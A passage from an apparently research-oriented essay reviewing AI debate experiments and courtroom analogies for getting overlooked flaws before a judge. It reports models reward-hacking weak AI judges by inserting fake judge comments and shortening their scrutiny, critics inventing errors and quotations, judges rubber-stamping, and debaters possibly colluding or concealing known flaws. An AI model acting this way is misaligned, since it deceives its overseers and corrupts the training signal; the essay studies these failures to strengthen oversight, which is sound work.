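When the judge could also see the claims, both rules produced about 94 percent accuracy. But judges in that setting mostly adopted the proposer's claim, so a correct verdict no longer showed that the cells were informative. An overseer who counted only correct verdicts could therefore miss uninformative cells.

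Forcing the two sides to disagree would also restore the incentive, but the experimenters advise against it because it is hard to tell whether two answers to an open-ended question really differ. They recommend testing the delayed choice in more realistic debates. The problem is relevant to the original proposal for AI debate, which lets both debaters give the same answer.

### Issues outside the debaters' view

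These experiments are well suited to measuring how advocates select from the evidence they have, because the researchers know the truth and can compare what the judge saw with everything the judge might have seen. Khan and colleagues' judges lacked information but not reasoning ability. Kenton and colleagues addressed this limitation in 2024 by also testing tasks that the judge could see in full.

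The designs show much less about issues that no debater notices. The strongest image programs cannot overlook a cell, because they calculate the effect of every one. Human and AI readers can miss a passage, but the researchers learn of this only if they notice the passage themselves when they check a wrong verdict.

The experiments also nearly always included the right answer among the judge's options. One exception in Michael and colleagues' experiment was a question about the specialties of two doctors. The options were "blood" and "brain" together, or "unknown", but in the story the doctors practised medicine and surgery. The debater assigned to blood and brain began by telling the judge that neither option was correct, and quoted the passage that proved it. The judge still had to choose one, so the debaters argued about what the question's writer had probably been thinking. The judge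 chose "unknown", which the researchers counted as correct because it matched the official answer.

A story also contains all the evidence about its own events, so a debater who has read the whole story has seen everything that bears on what happened to Pashkov. In a real dispute, relevant information can lie outside the case file. The lawyers in *Kennedy* could have read every page of theirs without learning about the military law.

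## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole task

In a visible-task experiment, the judge has the same material as the debaters, such as a programming problem and a program that may or may not solve it. The debaters are better at the task, but the judge can still find a flaw that nobody mentions, just as any justice in *Kennedy* could have looked up the military law. The debaters might help by pointing out flaws the judge would have missed, but they might also keep the judge from looking elsewhere.

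Early results were not encouraging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak AI models judge debates between stronger ones about mathematics, code, logic and images. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the hidden-story experiments and did little better than letting the judge answer alone. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

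### A critic that may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported clearer gains from a less combative design, in which the critic was free to agree with the proposer's solution. In Kenton and colleagues' closest version, one debater always had to disagree. Elasky and colleagues had the judge decide whether the solution was right after two rounds of speeches. For comparison, they ran a consultancy in which the proposer defended the solution alone. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Software can check the answers to both.

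They scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything when most solutions are right. The F1 score for one kind of verdict combines precision, the share of those verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of such cases that the judge identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 60 percent of solutions are right, a judge who approves them all is 60 percent accurate. That judge's F1 is 0.75 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.375.

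The table shows debate's gain over consultancy, in hundredths of macro-F1, and the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
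| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped three pairs and made no reliable difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. They came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. In each of the three pairs that improved, wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts.

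Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either is enough by itself. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate.

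A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account of the work, worried that debate could raise macro-F1 merely by making the judge less inclined to say yes. The researchers replied that debate also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong solutions, by 13 to 14 points in the same three pairs. When they added mathematics problems, debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject.

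The same reader objected that a critic free to agree is more like an elaborate grading tool than an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial. This may be why they found larger gains than Kenton and colleagues, since a critic that doesn't have to attack correct solutions gives the judge a more reliable signal. But they also used newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

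### Judges who stop checking

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82 percent of the time in consultancy, 31 percent in debate, and 16 percent when it saw only the critic's opening statement. This is the most direct evidence that an advocate can narrow a judge's attention. An AI model labelled the transcripts and no person checked the labels, so the size of the fall is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

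In one gpt-oss transcript, the proposer's program printed 4 when the input was zero, although the right answer was 1. The critic raised this case. The judge then drew up a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

In a contrasting example from the larger Qwen pair, a program was supposed to build a tree with given properties. The unaided judge approved it after trying the sample inputs and one trivial case. In the debate, the critic argued that the program accepted totals that no tree could have. This objection led the judge to make up a new input, work through it and find the error.

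The critic objected in both transcripts. Cases in which the critic endorsed a wrong solution matter more for understanding unraised issues. The next table gives figures for these cases, calculated from the counts that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Proposer and critic | Wrong solutions | Share of these that the critic endorsed | Chance that an endorsed solution was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 22% | 12% |
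| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 51% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 53% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 37% | 19% |

The critics left between about a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions unchallenged. Their endorsement still reduced the chance of an error by between a third and two thirds, but it was much weaker reassurance than a careful expert's would be. The critics had no incentive to hide flaws, so the errors they left unchallenged were ones they had missed.

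The judges seldom made up for this. In the three successful pairs, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues add in their June update that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder problems, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers also suspect the judge of "rubber stamping", even though they instructed it to verify the solution for itself. The high rates of checking in the first table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

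The critic and judge always came from the same model family. Another reader suggested that they might miss the same errors, and Elasky and colleagues thought this likely. If so, the judge is like a second copy of the critic and adds little protection against errors the critic missed.

A proposer's defence of its own work can also make the judge worse. On mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer defended it (consultancy), and 0.746 after a debate. The critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's speeches. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.641, 0.535 and 0.690 in the same conditions, so debate did improve on the solution alone, but by less than it improved on consultancy. An experiment that compares debate only with consultancy can therefore overstate how much advocates contribute.

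Later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs on puzzles and code, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals. A single independent check helped, but adding a second consultant to defend a separate solution did not, and it significantly lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score.

Debates can also reveal that the question is faulty. To repair a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues had AI models read debates about each task together with its instructions and tests. The models found problems in 646 of the tasks, most often ambiguous instructions. One task required a value for each day in a range, including the first and last. Both debaters produced ten values for ten days, but the official test required nine. A judge who can only mark a program right or wrong cannot report such a fault,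 so someone has to read the transcripts to find it.

### Human judges, AI judges and juries

Elasky and colleagues used only AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares AI judges with human ones. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argued for assigned statements about ten scientific and technological topics. The statements in one pair differed on whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They hid nothing from the judges, who simply knew little about the subject.

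The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Among people who read a debate and answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Because the debate group started ten points lower, final accuracy is a fairer comparison than improvement, and the debate group finished about nine points higher. But guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy, so 57.6 percent is still a poor score.

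A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, which was not reliably better than guessing, so it is unclear whether a debate helps people answer related questions that the debaters never discussed.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The experimenters suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the facts, and that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. That would explain why people gained more, and why AI judges gained so much in the experiments that hid a story from them. When judges already know the answer, a debate mostly gives the wrong side an opportunity to persuade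 them. In addition, one debater always had to defend a falsehood, unlike the critics in the design by Elasky and colleagues.

Several judges might notice more than a single judge would, but this depends on how they combine their views. A majority vote among people who had read the debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When groups of two to four people discussed the case after reading the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

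Discussion could make AI juries less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion. In juries of three copies that didn't have to agree, jurors in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for jurors in the majority. Minority jurors with a correct implanted belief gave up the right answer more often than those with a mistaken one adopted it. Juries made up of different models showed the opposite pattern, and the accuracy of those with seven members rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during discussion. Their members also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the improvement.

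A juror who noticed something that neither debater had mentioned would probably start in the minority. These results suggest that copies of the same model would often persuade that juror to drop the point, and that an overseer should record each juror's view before any discussion. The experiment did not test this directly, because the jurors argued about the debaters' two answers, not about omissions.

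### Persuasive style and real opposition

A debater can also win by presenting the same facts more persuasively. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. These judges had not read the stories and knew only the facts the debaters presented, so this was really a hidden-evidence experiment. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by adding length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to influence how judges read everything after it. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a reliable effect by itself.

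The design probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers kept only rewritten speeches that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding. The 88 participants who worked out which side was biased sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. A warning from the opponent might therefore have reduced the effect, although people who spot such tricks unaided may be more careful readers.

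Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the accuser went first may just have been easier.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with three other games between an overseer and a stronger system as the gap in ability widens. As Elasky and colleagues report, debate succeeded most often at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. The comparison assumes that the two debaters truly oppose each other, so it can't show what happens when both would prefer to leave something out. A better judge would not restore their motive to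 mention it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, likewise warns that misaligned debaters could easily collude, so it starts from models that do not yet collude and trains them to compete.

### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate. Training can improve both their arguments and their ability to fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points on questions about stories the judge couldn't see, without using the right answers as a reward. Training consultants produced no such improvement. But the experimenters assigned the answers that the debaters defended, so this doesn't show whether debate trains a model to give better answers of its own.

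*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this on competition mathematics. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the mistakes of whoever assigns it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge assigns the reward. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both proposer and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

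Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions, while the solutions' accuracy first rose and then fell. The model learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. Training also taught the model to make the judge look less closely, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

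With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, against 72.6 percent without a critic, and then stayed close to its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the debate runs learned at a quarter of the usual rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning may explain some of the stability.

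The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. It pointed out skipped steps, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. The team therefore limited its critiques to 150 words. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that this limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

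Part of the difficulty is that a critic can detect a flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the team trained a critic using the right answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, rewards during training also brought its accuracy back to nearly the normal peak. This was a mild test, since the model had not learned deception through earlier training. With a weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors, and the judge accepted them.

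Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate improved the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, though less than training on the right answers. But the judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it would first agree with the proposer and then attack in its final speech. The proposer still kept improving, apparently because a good solution had the best chance of approval even from a judge inclined to reject.

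The two studies therefore conflict on whether debate protects the judge. The critic had the last word in both main designs, so speaking order is unlikely to explain the difference. The DeepMind team penalised long critiques and used a more capable judge. When Wells and colleagues tried a stronger judge, it also began to reject correct solutions, but more gradually. The DeepMind team adds that the smaller model had little left to learn from the easier problems. Wells and colleagues report only one run per design, so chance may also have played a part.

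A second disagreement concerns rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that they did not help, and so did the DeepMind team with its ordinary judge. But when the team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable. Against this weakened judge, the trained critic regularly made up quotations, which the proposer could then correct. Untrained critics invent objections much less often, which may be why rebuttals made no difference in the earlier experiment.

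Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, approximated training with less compute by sampling many solutions and critiques and choosing those that did best with the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they found that critics improved accuracy but that selecting more persuasive critiques added little. But the DeepMind team found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. Selection can only pick arguments the model was already fairly likely to produce. During longer training, a proposer may discover tricks that a fixed critic never learns to answer.

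### How silence affects the training signal

The training method that Wells and colleagues used explains why an unraised issue escapes correction. The model writes eight solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward. Training then makes solutions more or less likely according to their advantage:

advantage = reward for the solution − average reward for the group

In the earlier payroll example, the AI system's program calculates wages correctly but saves employees' passwords in a public file. If four of its eight programs do this and neither the critic nor the judge notices, all eight receive a reward of 1. The average reward is also 1, so every program's advantage is zero, and training doesn't make the model less likely to expose passwords.

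When nobody points out the flaw, training can also make it more common. Suppose the careless programs are shorter and easier to follow, so the judge approves 90 percent of them and only 80 percent of the careful ones. If the two kinds are equally common and approval earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.85. The careless programs then have an advantage of 0.05, so training makes them more likely.

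The critic can reverse this even if it raises the flaw only some of the time. If it mentions the passwords in one debate out of five, and the judge then always rejects the program, approval of careless programs falls to 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8), below the rate for careful ones. With these numbers, the critic has to mention the flaw in more than one debate out of nine. Occasional objections can therefore correct a habit, provided they reduce the model's reward by more than the habit increases it.

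*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how far errors can spread when there is no critic. Wang trained small models on school mathematics against a single AI judge. In one combination, the judge's approval rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With one of the weaker judges, approval reached 100 percent and accuracy fell to 2 percent. The accepted mistakes could be very simple. A strong judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

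Wang attributes the problem to mistakes that each judge would have made from the start, which the models learned to exploit during training. More capable judges were fooled less, but all were fooled to some degree. When Wang rewarded the larger model for right answers instead, its accuracy improved by about five percentage points, so that model could have learned from the same procedure if the reward had been accurate.

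Experiments on mathematics can detect this kind of failure only when it changes the final answer. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, and they measured accuracy the same way. A solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as a success on both measures. A critic who exposed the bad reasoning without refuting the answer would not have qualified for a reward.

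After training, the team plans to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. Users will then see any flaws the debates failed to correct, without a critic to point them out.

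## Ways to bring out what the advocates omit

Courts have several ways to get a missing point before a judge, and most have a counterpart in AI oversight. *Trump v. Illinois* involved two of them. An outsider filed a brief arguing the point Illinois had dropped, and the justices then ordered both sides to address it. No method works for every reason advocates might omit a point, so an overseer needs some idea of why they omitted it.

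### Questions from the judge and the opponent

An American appeals court that notices a point the parties left out can order supplemental briefing, or further written argument on that point. The order sets a deadline and usually a length (3,000 words in one 2021 case), and the two sides often file at the same time. These briefs can help judges avoid mistakes. *Supplementing Supplemental Briefing* cites a 1997 case in which an appeals court in the District of Columbia acted on a point it had raised itself. Two legal scholars later argued that the court had missed a statute that would have led it to the opposite result.

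The equivalent in AI debate is a question from the judge, followed by an extra turn for each debater. This helps most when the advocates know about an issue but gain nothing by raising it. If the judge in the roof case asks whether the manufacturer recalled the tiles, the builder and the homeowner have to tell the truth or lie. A question can also prompt advocates to look for something they didn't know, or give them room to explain a point that didn't fit within the ordinary limits. If the original question excluded the right answer, the judge can widen it, but in all these cases the judge must first suspect that something is missing.

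Supplemental briefing is slow and sometimes wasteful. Utah's highest court heard one case in May 2018, ordered more briefs 16 months later, and decided it in June 2020. California's highest court ordered briefs in late 2018 and resolved the case more than a year later without reaching the question it had asked. *Supplementing Supplemental Briefing* also argues that the practice makes judges more willing to raise their own points, because the extra briefs make doing so look like part of the normal contest. A judge who asks a very specific question has probably done a lot of research already and may have half decided the answer. The parties then argue within the judge's framing, which makes the judge almost a third advocate. The article relies on examples because its author doubts that statistics would settle the matter when so many factors differ between cases.

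An overseer of AI systems could reduce this risk by dividing the work between two copies of the judge. The first would read the debate and write neutral questions, and the second would decide the case from the debaters' answers without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The second copy would probably have the same gaps in its knowledge, but it would not be inclined to favor a theory it had formed while writing the questions.

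Evidence that a judge's questions help is stronger for consultancy than for debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's research, Bowman (2023) said that debates between people were only 68 percent as long as consultancies. Judges facing a lone consultant had to ask about many more things to avoid missing something important. In a debate, the opponent does much of that questioning, which may be why the judges in Khan and colleagues' study did as well with finished transcripts as when they could ask questions.

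In court, the opponent can also cross-examine witnesses. If AI debaters had to answer each other's questions, one who was hiding something would have to disclose it, lie or visibly refuse. The opponent usually knows the case better than the judge and wants the damaging answer. However, the experiment with Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong suggests that the opponent needs a clue about what to ask. Cross-examination also fails when both sides prefer silence on a point, because neither will ask about it. The judge's own questions are then more useful.

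A judge who senses a gap but can't identify it can still decline to give a confident verdict. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50–50 if neither debater has made a complete case, even if one argued much better. In his group's experiment with human debaters, judges were wrong on 16 percent of questions but confidently wrong on only 6 or 7 percent, so they lacked confidence in more than half of their wrong answers. Withholding all low-confidence verdicts would have avoided those errors but also lost some correct answers. Withholding verdicts also doesn't help when the judge doesn't notice the gap, which is why Bowman worries about kinds of argument that people keep misjudging however much feedback they receive.

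### Outsiders and extra critics

An amicus is an outsider who may have knowledge and interests that the parties lack, so it can help both when the advocates are unaware of an issue and when they share a reason not to raise it. An amicus supplied the ground on which the Supreme Court decided *Mapp v. Ohio*. If no volunteer appears, the Court can appoint a lawyer, as it did in *Dickerson*. According to Frost, nearly every term the Court either adds a question to a case or assigns an amicus to argue an issue the parties have no interest in discussing. The judges can appoint someone only for an issue they have already spotted, whereas a volunteer may raise one they have never considered. But volunteers choose their cases, and few will file a brief in an ordinary debt case.

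The closest AI counterpart is a critic built by a different company. As calculated earlier, a second critic helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7 percent. Of the errors that at least one of two reviewers found, both found 37 to 46 percent when they were different models, compared with 52 percent when they were the same model.

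The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, being a better reviewer, rather than from the difference between models. A mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the original model. The data also have problems. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Even the mixed pair missed about 65 of the 150 errors.

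Models from different companies can also share blind spots. Song describes an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more closely correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that mixing model families in a jury did not by itself make the jurors' errors independent. Song cites another experiment in which AI reviews of research papers concentrated on technical validity and overlooked novelty, compared with reviews by human experts. If critics from every company overlook novelty, adding more of them will not raise the question, but a human outsider might.

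An extra critic can also do harm. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied critics that advise an automated search for good machine-learning models. The search keeps the best result found so far, so it tolerates random bad advice but not errors that consistently point in one direction. Better critics did less harm, but no level of ability made a critic safe in every setting. The task is far from debate, but the paper's practical advice to compare results with and without a critic before relying on one applies to both.

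### How much critics find and how much they invent

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave early evidence that AI critics help people notice omissions. Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of long texts, and some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Reviewers who also saw eight AI criticisms found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those working alone. Both groups took about as long, and the writers of the misleading summaries judged nearly the same share of their criticisms valid (71 percent with AI help, 73 percent without). Summaries are a favourable case, because the reviewer can check each criticism against the source text.

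In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an LLM critic on code from OpenAI's training data. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other programmers from the same pool then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers, but it also made many more trivial objections and reported more bugs that did not exist.

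Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by rewarding longer or shorter critiques, but did not know which balance would be best for training. People working with the critic wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the critic's own but contained fewer invented bugs, largely because they deleted some of its comments. They added comments less often than they deleted them, so they were better at removing false alarms than at noticing what the critic had missed.

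The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases that person lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. Part of that difference may be because the critic picked out answers that a person could have marked down even without a critique.

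Critics mainly help when the advocates or the judge have failed to see something. They can also make a point easier to convey, because checking a specific objection takes less skill than finding it. But asking a critic for more objections can make the important one harder to notice, and someone has to spend time rejecting the rest.

### Making advocates disclose what hurts them

Lawyers must disclose adverse legal authority they know about, but this duty doesn't cover law they don't know or facts such as the tile recall. When a lawyer appears before a judge without an opponent, for example to ask for an emergency order, the American Bar Association's model rules also require them to disclose every important fact they know, including those that hurt their case. By the same reasoning, an AI consultant should have a stronger duty to disclose than an AI debater, because nobody else is there to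 correct it.

An AI system may be able to detect a flaw but not report it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two answers, then choosing between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used the model's written criticisms, after a person had judged how serious they were. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information that its criticisms leave out.

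That held for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the reverse was true for addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap was no smaller in larger models. However, the estimate might reflect something other than a recognised flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may identify the writer by style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes.

Newer models that reason in writing before answering can also leave errors unmentioned. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning. The model sometimes still reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this silent correction, and they could strengthen or weaken error detection by adjusting it. An overseer who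 saw this pattern might ask the model whether it had found a mistake, although the experiments did not test this.

A rule requiring disclosure needs some way to punish concealment. Suppose a debater's chance of winning falls from 80 to 30 percent if it admits a flaw in its own answer, and a win earns one point. Hiding the flaw then gains it half a point on average. If a later audit catches one hidden flaw in ten, the penalty must exceed five points to make admitting the flaw the better choice. If the audit catches half, any penalty above one point is enough. Penalizing concealment in this way is consistent with the finding by Kartik and colleagues that rival advocates disclose more when concealment carries a penalty.

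It is hard to prove that a debater knew about a flaw it left out, though the model's internal patterns might one day supply evidence. Penalizing every missed flaw would also punish honest ignorance, and debaters would protect themselves by listing every conceivable doubt. Penalizing only known flaws would require evidence of what the model knew, and could teach it to avoid looking for flaws in its own work. The design by Elasky and colleagues avoids some of these problems by rewarding a separate critic for accurate findings, including the finding that an answer is sound.

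### Judges and experts who investigate

A judge can also look for the missing facts directly. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow American judges to question witnesses, call their own witnesses and appoint experts, although they seldom appoint experts. The American Bar Association's model code forbids judges to research the facts of a case privately. A court-appointed expert must report any findings to both parties, and either side may question the expert in court.

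An expert can supply a fact that neither advocate knew, or one that both wanted to hide, and can explain a technical point the judge could not otherwise follow. The experiment by Block and colleagues suggests that an investigation by the court is most useful when the opponent has no clue to a hidden fact. But experts cost money, and in civil cases the parties usually pay. A court that relies on one expert takes on that expert's blind spots, and may treat the expert's opinion as neutral when others in the field would disagree.

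Judges can more safely investigate the law. *Supplementing Supplemental Briefing* cites research finding that judges tend to apply the right legal rule even when the lawyers' briefs are faulty. It also quotes a federal judge who wrote that a judge is neither "a pig hunting for truffles" in the parties' papers nor "a potted plant".

An AI judge with tools could run a program, search a database of product recalls or consult a reference work. In the payroll example, it could find the public file of passwords just by running the program and listing the files it creates. Routine checks like these can reveal problems outside the question the debaters are competing to answer.

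People and AI judges don't always use the tools they have well. The programmers who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could run it and look things up, but they still missed many bugs that the critic found. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked some specialist knowledge and the bugs were difficult. An AI judge may also stop checking once an advocate has given it something to look at, as the gpt-oss judge did. It would make sense for the judge to run its checks before reading the debate, then show both debaters the results and let them respond.

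### Debaters who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the contest between advocates, whereas the remedies so far add someone or something to it. Two AI models that disagree about a question try to find the premise or step that divides them, called the crux. In each round, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. Neither model has to defend a side, so neither loses by admitting a weakness. The method therefore addresses omissions that come from the advocates' incentives, and reducing a dispute to its crux may make it easier to convey.

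The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects. On each question, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

| Pair of models | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Collaboration | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
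| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |

Overall, judges answered 62.1 percent of questions correctly with collaboration and 49.2 percent with debate. Much of that gap is due to debate's poor results, since judges who read two separate cases (double consultancy) were right 57.0 percent of the time. With the first pair, double consultancy beat collaboration, and an overseer who always trusted Claude Sonnet 4 would have beaten both. By that standard, only the second pair gained from talking to each other.

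The benefit also depended on the judge. With the first pair of models, collaboration raised the weakest judges' accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points compared with debate, but lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from a conflict between debaters that weak ones cannot. They did not repeat this comparison with the second pair.

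The models reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and the judge whose choices Jiang and colleagues tracked accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Given that judge's accuracy, the models must have ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to about a third of the questions, even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It is a serious problem for an overseer because the final answers no longer show the disagreement that would have warned the judge. Showing the judge each model's first answer and original reasons would preserve that warning.

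The method also assumes that the models are honest, since two dishonest models could agree to leave something out. Even honest models may both be unaware of the same fact. The experiment did not let judges ask questions, so it does not show whether an active judge could break an agreement trap.

### An audit with planted flaws

An overseer can plant flaws to estimate which of these remedies is worth adopting. The overseer takes answers known to be correct, inserts one decisive flaw into some of them, and runs the usual debate without telling the advocates or the judge which answers have changed. For each planted flaw, the overseer records whether an advocate raised it and whether the judge then rejected the answer.

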